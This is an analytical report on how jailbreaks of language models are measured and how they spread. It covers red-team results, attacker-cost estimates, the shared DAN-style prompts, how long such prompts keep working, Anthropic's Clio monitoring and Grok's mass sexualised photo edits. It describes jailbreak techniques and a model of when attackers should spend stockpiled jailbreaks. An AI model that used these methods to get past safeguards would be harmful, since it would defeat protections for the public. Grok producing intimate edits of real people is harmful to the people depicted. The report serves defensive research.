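| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including multi-step tasks |
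| Fable 5 | Cyberattacks | A few hours, then about 2 days | Single answers, then some steps of longer tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch |

The last three rows are not a ranking. The institute said its time on Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to long tasks. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on whether answers to single questions count as a failure.

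A developer can also change the safeguards between the test and the launch. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute broke them, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further work to turn up similar ones, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor.

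### Cost to an attacker

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures a model's robustness by how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, built a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and calculated the spending for an attacker who has the toolkit.

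Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000, which is more than 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5.

These differences in protection matter because an attacker can try another model if one refuses. If all four models could help equally with a given crime, the main effect of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards would be that the criminal used Grok instead. The safeguards do more good when the best-protected models can do things the others can't.

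The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit but little skill. Someone without the toolkit would spend more, because they would have to build something like it. An expert could spend less by learning from each success. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and says that passing its test does not certify a model as secure.

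The results for GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of measure matters. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit found none. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. But the toolkit also searches automatically through known components, while a specialist invents new ones, so a model that is hard to break with the toolkit can still take a specialist only an afternoon.

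### GPT-5 and Fable 5 meet the public

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after about 5,000 hours of red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders. Within a day, at least three groups of researchers said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two security companies reported getting instructions for a petrol bomb after three or four messages. Another ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6 per cent. The score rose to 57.1 per cent when the tester added a basic system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

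The 5,000 hours may still have been useful. They did not all go on petrol bombs, and the institute's results suggest that a model can be weak on that subject but well defended against biological misuse. Davies's team had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 before this and helped to block a number of attacks, which the public could not see because they no longer worked. A fair test of the 5,000 hours would compare GPT-5 with the same model without the fixes, and nobody outside OpenAI could do that.

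Within 48 hours of Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced that the model was "liberated". Pliny described using several AI agents together to get information on subjects that included cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published screenshots and what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic argued that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but that the classifiers guarding against the worst harms run separately from the model and were still working. The company also reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the classifiers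 to produce dangerous content.

In such disputes, people tend to use "jailbreak" for three different things. The weakest is a claim, where someone says they got past the safeguards and perhaps posts a screenshot. A demonstration requires that other people can confirm the output came from the model in question, ideally by repeating the attack. A confirmed harmful capability also requires someone with the right expertise to confirm that the output is accurate and would help an attacker do something that existing tools would not.

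Pliny's announcement was a claim, though parts of it may have been a demonstration. The leaked system prompt is not evidence of harm, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The GPT-5 reports were closer to demonstrations because named companies described their methods, but instructions for a petrol bomb are not secret and do not amount to a new capability. The institute's work on Fable 5 was a demonstration by experts in a field where harm is more plausible, and it received far less attention than Pliny's post.

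Anthropic's rebuttal also has a weakness, because the company was judging its own product and had an interest in finding it sound. A review of usage can also find only what the monitoring catches. However, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. By then, Amazon researchers had reported a narrower way past the safeguards, which led to the export control directive that took Fable 5 offline.

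0DIN, a bug bounty company that keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tries them all on every new model, ran a more systematic check on the first day. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and only 11 on Fable 5. The test on Fable 5 ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so the true number was probably higher. 0DIN sells security testing and benefits from showing that every model has weaknesses. Still, it used the same approach on all three models, so the decline is more informative than any single announcement.

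Hall does not say what the 11 jailbreaks got the model to do. Some may have produced mild rule-breaking on subjects the classifiers do not cover. That would fit with the unnamed partner's prelaunch test, in which none of 30 public jailbreaks got help with cyberattacks.

### Counting hours

Journalists often report how many hours passed between a launch and the first jailbreak. This number is easy to understand, but it is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works, partly because a claimed jailbreak about petrol bombs counts just as much as a universal jailbreak for biology would.

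How soon someone finds a jailbreak depends partly on how many people are trying. Suppose one person would need 10,000 hours on average to find one, and each person searches independently with the same small chance of success every minute. If 100,000 people searched at once, the first success would come after about six minutes on average. A popular model would therefore be jailbroken sooner than an obscure one with identical safeguards.

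A similar calculation shows how quickly the public can overtake a developer's testers. If a model has 100 million users and one in 1,000 spends ten minutes of the first day trying to break it, those 100,000 people will spend about 16,700 hours in total. If that time is spread evenly over the day, they will pass the 5,000 hours of testing on GPT-5 in a little over seven hours, and the 1,000 hours of bounty testing on Fable 5 in under an hour and a half.

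However, these hours are much less useful than an expert's. Many users will paste in the same prompt from the same post, and a thousand people repeating an attack learn little more than the first one did. The institute's expert spent seven hours building on what each failure had shown, whereas 42 strangers who spend ten minutes each will put in the same total time but mostly make the same early mistakes. Results from Fable 5 fit this pattern. About 1,000 hours of short attempts in the bounty produced two narrow jailbreaks, while a few days of concentrated work by Trajectory Labs and the institute got noticeably further.

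If an hour of casual effort were worth a hundredth of an expert hour, the public's first day would still come to 167 expert hours, more than 20 times what the institute needed for its second system. Nobody knows the right ratio, and for an attack that requires specialist tools, casual effort may be worth almost nothing. But the public includes a few experts, tries things in many languages and for many odd reasons, and can use the API, which the bounty participants lacked. Once one person succeeds, online communities can pass the method on to people who could never have found it themselves.

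A developer can learn more from the first days of use by recording who got past the safeguards, what they obtained, how much work it took and whether others could repeat it. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 privately, and OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again.

### Whether attackers are holding back

A quiet first week might also mean that the best attackers are waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block. Someone with a good one might therefore save it for a later model that can do more damage or earn more money.

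The calculation has two parts. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, so after a wait of *t* months it is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Meanwhile, models' capabilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it had at the start, so its value is multiplied by 1 + *t*/τ. The attacker wants to maximise the product:

U(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*) × (1 + *t*/τ)

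An attacker gains most by waiting *h*/ln 2 − τ months to use a jailbreak, where *h* is its half-life in months, or by using it at once if the result is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, based on an estimate by the research group METR of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. If the half-life is a year, the best wait is about 13 months, and the attacker can expect to gain about 1.9 times as much as by using the jailbreak today. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker gains most by using it at once.

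Much depends on how long secret jailbreaks keep working, which nobody has measured. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but jailbreaks may not last nearly as long. The fall from 130 to 11 in 0DIN's catalogue suggests that known jailbreaks can stop working quickly when a developer strengthens its safeguards. The results of Chang and colleagues also suggest that a method perfected on one model may not be the best one for its successor, at least where it exploits learned refusals. A secret method that relies on splitting up a task rather than on particular wording might last longer.

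The model also leaves out impatience. A fraudster with bills to pay may prefer $100 now to a chance of $400 next year, and a gang member may worry that a colleague will sell the method first. A well-funded group that already stockpiles software flaws, such as an intelligence service, is more likely to be patient. The author thinks it reasonably likely that some groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but offers no direct evidence, and successful stockpiling would leave very little evidence to find.

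The argument that people may hold back good attacks weakens evidence from the public more than evidence from testers. A red-teamer who is paid by the hour or works at a government institute has no reason to save a good attack for later. A bounty hunter might save one if it were worth much more than the $25,000 on offer.

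## How jailbreaks spread among users and how long they last

People who share jailbreaks leave a public record that researchers can use to trace where methods appear, how users rework them and when they stop working. The record misses jailbreaks that people keep for later, and it overrepresents people who like to post, most of whom write in English.

Shen, Chen and colleagues made the first systematic collection of jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now* (2023), covering December 2022 to December 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. As a check, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

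### Where methods first appear

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62 and 100 per cent of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found. From September, more than 75 per cent came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users upload prompts for others to run. A method usually began on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Some took much longer to leave Discord, where people need an invitation to join a community's server. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

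Discord was the largest source in a 2025 collection that did not cover prompt-sharing websites. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran automated collectors on Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub from January to May of that year. The collectors searched for 127 keywords, and a language model then judged each post's relevance. Of the 198 distinct methods that remained, 42.9 per cent came from Discord, 31.3 per cent from Reddit, 18.2 per cent from GitHub and 7.6 per cent from the forums. The paper describes the Discord methods as "first-seen" there, but the study took a single snapshot and did not follow posts between platforms, so some of them may have started elsewhere.

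Researchers who date every post they collect can still miss a jailbreak's origin. The earliest DAN prompt in Shen and colleagues' data is from 8 January 2023, but Walker had posted his on Reddit in December 2022.

Anyone tracking jailbreaks of a new model should sample open forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing sites together, and record both when each prompt was posted and when they found it. Shen and colleagues searched a public directory of Discord servers for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest matches, and found six with suitable channels. This is a practical way to start, but it misses small private servers, whose members probably have the most reason to hide their activity.

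The format of a platform also limits what researchers can learn from it. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studied communities that make sexual deepfakes of real people. On the message board 4chan, posts were short replies within a focused discussion, so the researchers could distinguish people teaching a technique from people asking for help. That classification did not work on Reddit, where posts were long and self-contained. The researchers instead searched the Reddit posts for the names of 54 commercial "nudification" apps, which left 3,683 posts, or 4.7 per cent of their Reddit data. Comparing the number of "teachers" on the two platforms would therefore mostly measure differences in how people write there.

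### Who devises them

In Shen and colleagues' data, 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. The most prolific account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over about 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Following those 28 accounts would be an efficient way to get early warning, but it would miss a lot. Of the 129 prompts the researchers tested from outside the most popular groups, 16 worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

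Inventing a jailbreak for 2023-era models did not take much expertise. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) recruited 92 people who had used ChatGPT before and split them evenly into novices and experts by their self-rated knowledge of jailbreaking. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Everyone was asked to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible, and could make as many or as few attempts as they liked.

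Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, and 21 then made small changes such as telling the model to override its restrictions. None of these attempts worked. Experts mostly imitated prompts they already knew, even reusing names like DAN, and succeeded more often. But the novices' ideas were more varied, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples. Some of them presented the request as a way to protect people, an approach the researchers had not found online, and everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer.

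AI seems to have helped more by retrying prompts automatically than by advising participants. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best results (p = 0.116), though with 46 people on each side, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also built an automated system that repeatedly rewrote prompts and learned from the model's replies. Given 766 of the participants' failed prompts and up to 100 rounds for each, it made 729 work.

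The task was fairly easy, since misinformation was the category in which jailbreaks worked best when the same researchers tested existing prompts. The study therefore supports the claim that ordinary people could get past an early chatbot's refusals on a weakly guarded subject. It provides little evidence about whether they could get past the classifiers on a 2026 model, which experts have spent hours or days trying to bypass.

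People who jailbreak chatbots vary in motive as well as skill. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of chatbot users in which 13 to 14 per cent of participants gave each of three reasons for jailbreaking: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits, and getting information it had refused to provide. Very new and very long-standing users jailbroke chatbots more than others did.

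### Telling a variant from a new method

Users constantly rename, shorten and combine prompts, so the number of jailbreaks in a collection depends on which versions the collector counts as the same. Shen and colleagues compared every pair of prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to find clusters of linked prompts. This reduced 1,405 prompts to 131 groups of similar texts, which they call "communities".

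About nine in ten of these groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these smaller groups appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that users copy and vary the prompts that work, while the rest disappear.

Edit distance is good at detecting copying, but it misses copies that have been translated or thoroughly reworded. Gasmi and colleagues compared meanings instead. They converted each prompt to a list of numbers representing its content and merged prompts whose lists were at least 85 per cent similar, which helped to reduce 352 candidates to 198. This method catches rewording better, but it may merge two different tricks that use the same story.

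Yu and colleagues kept every variant of DAN in their collection of 448 jailbreak prompts. They had people read the prompts, then sorted them into ten patterns by how each was meant to work. They also altered one widely effective prompt piece by piece. Changing the names of its fictional characters made little difference, but removing some of its central instructions cut its success almost by half. A new persona name is therefore weak evidence that a prompt uses a new method.

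Researchers studying how a jailbreak prompt spreads need counts that group prompts by wording. To decide what to fix, a developer needs to group them by how they work, and can test whether two prompts belong together by checking if a fix for one also stops the other.

### How long a method keeps working

To test how well shared prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering. They repeated each combination five times, for 107,250 tests per model. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question; a general description of the subject did not count. They then ran the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates.

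| Version of GPT-3.5 | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model answered about 41 per cent of the questions without a jailbreak, partly because it rarely refused questions on some subjects covered by OpenAI's rules, such as political lobbying and legal advice. The March version answered 5 per cent of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52 per cent with one.

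By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak prompt than without one. It even refused to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak prompt. This suggests that OpenAI had taught it, or a hidden filter, to recognise the prompts. But OpenAI had blocked familiar wording more thoroughly than the ideas behind it. When the researchers reworded the prompts automatically, the average success rate rose from 10 per cent to between 27 and 39 per cent, usually within ten tries.

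The public prompts lost little effectiveness from March to June but were far less effective by November. The argument that attackers might stockpile jailbreaks assumed instead that a secret method becomes steadily less likely to work. If secret methods behave like the public prompts, an attacker's main risk is the next big update, and waiting a week or a month before that update adds little risk.

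Five prompts worked more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Anyone could have copied it during that time, though it may not have worked on every model version released then.

A jailbreak approach can keep working after its original prompts stop spreading. The group of prompts containing DAN stopped spreading after October 2023, yet DAN-style role play was still the most successful combined strategy in a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025). It worked in 31.8 per cent of attempts, excluding one unusually easy task. Newer safeguards may be better at stopping old approaches. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that several established methods either failed on GPT-5.6 Sol or were stopped by filters before reaching the model. The paper's own newer method worked much less well than it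 had on earlier models.

A retest should record which part of the system stopped each attempt, since a developer can change a filter overnight without changing the model. It should also run every prompt more than once. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score within ten runs. Someone who tried such a prompt once could have reported it as either no longer working or fully effective.

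Methods may now transfer less well between developers than they did in 2023. Shen and colleagues' best prompts, written for ChatGPT, worked at least 91 per cent of the time on each of four models from other organisations. In 2025, Gasmi and colleagues tried 71 ways of disguising a prompt, such as rewording it or adding an emotional appeal. Only 16.9 per cent of them worked more than 2 per cent of the time on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The figures are hard to compare because the first covers only the best prompts, while the second covers all 71 disguises. But developers can no longer assume they know whether a jailbreak for a rival's model will work on theirs.

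### What a toxicity score misses

Collections of shared prompts contain only what people chose to show others. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) covers ordinary use by combining six public datasets that together contain 2.22 million conversations between people and language models. Most of the conversations came from the general public, and some came from public hacking events and a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations.

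The 2.22 million conversations were too many to read, so the researchers used software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored at least 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5 per cent of the total.

They then compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three. They concluded that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity not much above ordinary talk, and that defenders may not face an endless arms race.

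Toxicity is a poor test of whether someone has got past a safeguard. A calm, well-organised guide to making a weapon would score low, so the conversation would count as normal. Someone who swears at a chatbot and gets an insult back would count as a successful jailbreaker, although the exchange might harm nobody. Many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look polite, and a definition based on toxicity tends to miss them.

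Shen and colleagues also scored answers for toxicity, using a different tool but the same threshold. Only 0.01 per cent of the answers to prompts from the DAN group were toxic, compared with more than 22 per cent for a group whose prompts demanded swearing in every sentence. A count based on toxicity would therefore have missed the DAN group almost entirely.

Creo and colleagues' main finding therefore applies to rude conversations more than to jailbreaks. It may still be true of jailbreaks, since the novices studied by Yu and colleagues succeeded with a few plain sentences. But Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreaks were on average one and a half times as long as other shared prompts, and grew longer over the year.

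### Are newer models safer?

Creo and colleagues also looked at change over time in WildChat, the only one of their datasets with dates over a long enough period. Users' toxicity stayed about the same from month to month, while the toxicity of the models' answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. The effect size was −0.217, which means that a randomly chosen answer from after the change would be more toxic than one from before it about 39 per cent of the time, ignoring ties. The researchers attributed the fall to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that models were becoming safer while users' behaviour stayed the same.

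Gasmi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for Anthropic's models. They applied their 71 disguises to each of the 198 methods and tried the results on nine commercial models. The success rate was 0.9 per cent for Claude Haiku and 1.3 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 4.1 per cent for the newer and more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 1.9 per cent for a version of GPT-4 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-4.5.

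Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Creo and colleagues observed real users in 2023 and counted toxic answers. Gasmi and colleagues gave every model the same attacks in 2025 and looked for harmful content. A model can become more polite without becoming harder to jailbreak. Something like this may have happened in June 2023, when toxic answers fell in WildChat but Shen and colleagues' prompts worked almost as well on the new version of GPT-3.5 as on the old one.

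The evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable is also thin. It comes from five Claude models at one point in time, and OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern. The testers reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, which may have added filters of its own. They also classed 44.9 per cent of all answers as "neutral", meaning neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, and this share was about twice as high for Claude 4 Sonnet as for GPT-4.5. If a tenth of the neutral answers were useful to an attacker, the overall success rate would rise from 2 per cent to about 6.5 per cent. Another analysis in the same paper covers 22,152 test runs and gives success rates of 11 to 17 per cent, which are difficult to reconcile with the 2 per cent figure.

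The Claude trend has not continued consistently. Far fewer of the known jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5 than on the weaker Opus models before it, though Fable 5 also had stronger classifiers. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested 11 methods on 12 models and found that success fell on more recent models, but that larger ones could be more susceptible because they were better at following complicated prompts.

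Measuring how much jailbreak resistance has improved would require testing old and new prompts on both old and new models. Suppose last year's prompts worked 40 per cent of the time on last year's model but work only 5 per cent of the time on this year's, where new prompts work 30 per cent of the time. Retesting only the old prompts would suggest an eightfold improvement, but the success rate for someone using current prompts would have fallen only from 40 to 30 per cent. Testing the new prompts on the old model would show whether users had become better at writing them.

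The researchers would have to repeat this for every release from several developers, run each prompt about ten times, and judge each answer by whether it fully met the harmful request. Huang and colleagues use this standard, having found that other studies relied on measures ranging from refusal keywords to toxicity. To separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same safety training, switch off their classifiers, and compare the results. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but only the developers can do it with Claude or GPT.

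### Collecting prompts after the Reddit ban

Collecting prompts for such a study would now be harder. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that on 18 December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users. It had about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues collected prompts from it. The notice on the page cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. According to The Star (2025), users had been swapping prompts to make Google's Gemini alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis, and a Reddit spokesperson said that site rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media.

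At about the same time, X changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb reported that displaced Reddit users were filling Discord servers, but gave no numbers. The ban probably made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find by chance. It also moved some of the discussion to places where developers and researchers see less of it and where members may ask each other to keep methods secret, as they did in 2023.

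Posts that remain on Reddit reach researchers late. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play with chatbots, used Reddit's official access programme for researchers, which withheld the most recent seven months of posts. In Shen and colleagues' data, a typical small group of jailbreak prompts lasted 42 days, so it would have disappeared about half a year before researchers could collect it through the programme. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months, so a researcher who relied on the programme would often be testing prompts on models they were not written for.

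People who post in public have not necessarily agreed to be studied. Shen and colleagues did not try to identify anyone and reported only totals, and Gasmi and colleagues replaced account names with codes. These precautions may not be enough for a small forum, where a distinctive story can identify its author. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* drew on a small community of people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, and mixed their posts with similar ones from larger forums to protect the community's members.

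Discord raises a harder problem because a researcher with an invitation can read messages that members wanted to keep within the server. Jailbreak forums can also contain pictures of people who never posted there, such as the women in the Gemini photographs. A researcher studying jailbreak methods rarely needs the pictures or usernames and can avoid storing them.

Researchers have to decide whom to tell about a method as well as whether to publish it. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, which developed Vicuna, had acknowledged the report. Gasmi and colleagues promised to notify developers within 48 hours of any method scoring 80 or more on their 100-point risk scale. The highest score in their data was 47, so the rule never applied.

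## Finding the uses nobody planned for

A developer can look for jailbreaks by searching for refusals, flagged messages and known prompts, but these searches don't help much with uses that break no visible rule. Finding those uses requires examining how large numbers of people use a model, without knowing in advance what to look for, and most of their conversations with it are private.

### How Clio summarises conversations

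Anthropic built a system called Clio that finds unplanned uses of the company's own models, so that staff do not have to read the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched.

Suppose a tenant asks Claude for help with a letter about a broken boiler. A model first writes a short description of the task, such as "help writing a complaint to a landlord", leaving out names and other private details. Clio also records simple facts about the conversation, including its language and number of messages. It then turns the description into a list of numbers that represent what the description means, as Gasmi and colleagues did with jailbreak prompts.

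The k-means algorithm sorts the conversations into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. A large sample can produce thousands of groups, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy, and an analyst can go from a broad group such as "writing assistance" to a narrower one such as letters to landlords. The analyst can also colour the groups by how fast they are growing or how often Claude refused.

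Before analysts see anything, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes summaries that could still identify someone. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to do it every day after a launch. However, the privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how private information could leak from summaries like these.

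Discarding small groups can hide new uses, because a new use usually starts with few people. Suppose users hold 100 million conversations in a week, the developer samples one million, and Clio drops any group with fewer than 50. A new use with 10,000 conversations would contribute about 100 to the sample and could appear as a separate group. A new use with 2,000 would contribute about 20, so Clio would drop it before analysts saw it.

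For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the size limit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, then ran Clio because it did not think its testers could have anticipated every risk. The company has also used Clio to find mistakes in its classifiers. A model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and the company looked for groups where the scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group about unconstrained role play with sensitive themes.

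Clio detects patterns across many conversations, so it cannot identify an isolated case of extreme misuse. It also cannot determine what users intended or did afterwards. The published results cover individuals on Claude's free and Pro plans and exclude business and API customers. Anthropic includes some API traffic in its safety investigations, but not traffic from organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. A use that began inside one of those organisations could therefore grow for months before Clio detected it.

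### Usage studies and donated conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch until July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it. According to the HBS AI Institute, software removed identifying details from the messages and classifiers sorted them, so no member of the research team saw what users had written. The institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, whereas OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives 1.5 million.

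Sorting messages into categories chosen in advance works well for measuring how common a known use is, but it is less likely than Clio's grouping to reveal a use that nobody thought to list. A product's users also change. ChatGPT's early adopters were disproportionately male, and the gender gap has since narrowed dramatically, so what a developer learns in the first weeks may not describe later users.

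These studies also depend on companies' willingness to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that developers face competitive pressure to keep such data private. When companies do publish, they tend to report figures only for large groups of users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of Bing Copilot conversations, gives only figures that combine more than 200 users.

Outsiders can study public collections of conversations such as WildChat, whose contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. People with something to hide had good reason to avoid this arrangement, which also offered little to paying subscribers. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public collections, they found many requests to write prompts for image generators in WildChat and more conversations testing a model's abilities and limits in the other, LMSYS. The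 share of jailbreaks that Creo and colleagues found in public datasets may therefore not reflect ordinary use.

Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid volunteers to share their ChatGPT or Gemini conversations. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants uploaded their histories to a tool that labelled each conversation, then sent the researchers only the labels. The study accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had held more than 50 conversations, which left out newcomers and occasional users. Stigma also discourages people from sharing their AI conversations at all. Removing names may not fully reassure them, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) investigates what AI systems can still infer about people from histories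 with the names removed.

### Grok and the edited photographs

Outsiders could measure one unplanned use directly because it happened in public. On 29 December 2025 the social network X offered users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok's X account to change it, and see the result in the same thread.

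Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making a sexual fake used to take four steps: getting a suitable tool, obtaining a picture of the victim, generating the fake in private, and distributing it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with one public reply.

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The Guardian reported that a doctoral researcher in Dublin, who examined a sample of about 500 posts, found users coaching one another on what to ask for.

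At least four groups counted the images, and their results differ widely. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), the earliest, used posts from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly, so it includes a few days before the feature opened. Conger and colleagues, journalists at The New York Times, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classified a random sample with an OpenAI model. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X had imposed restrictions.

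| Who counted | Dates | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations with images | Requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

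CCDH estimates that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at the requests. Its total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a description. It also includes images of people in swimwear, some of whom may have asked for the edit themselves.

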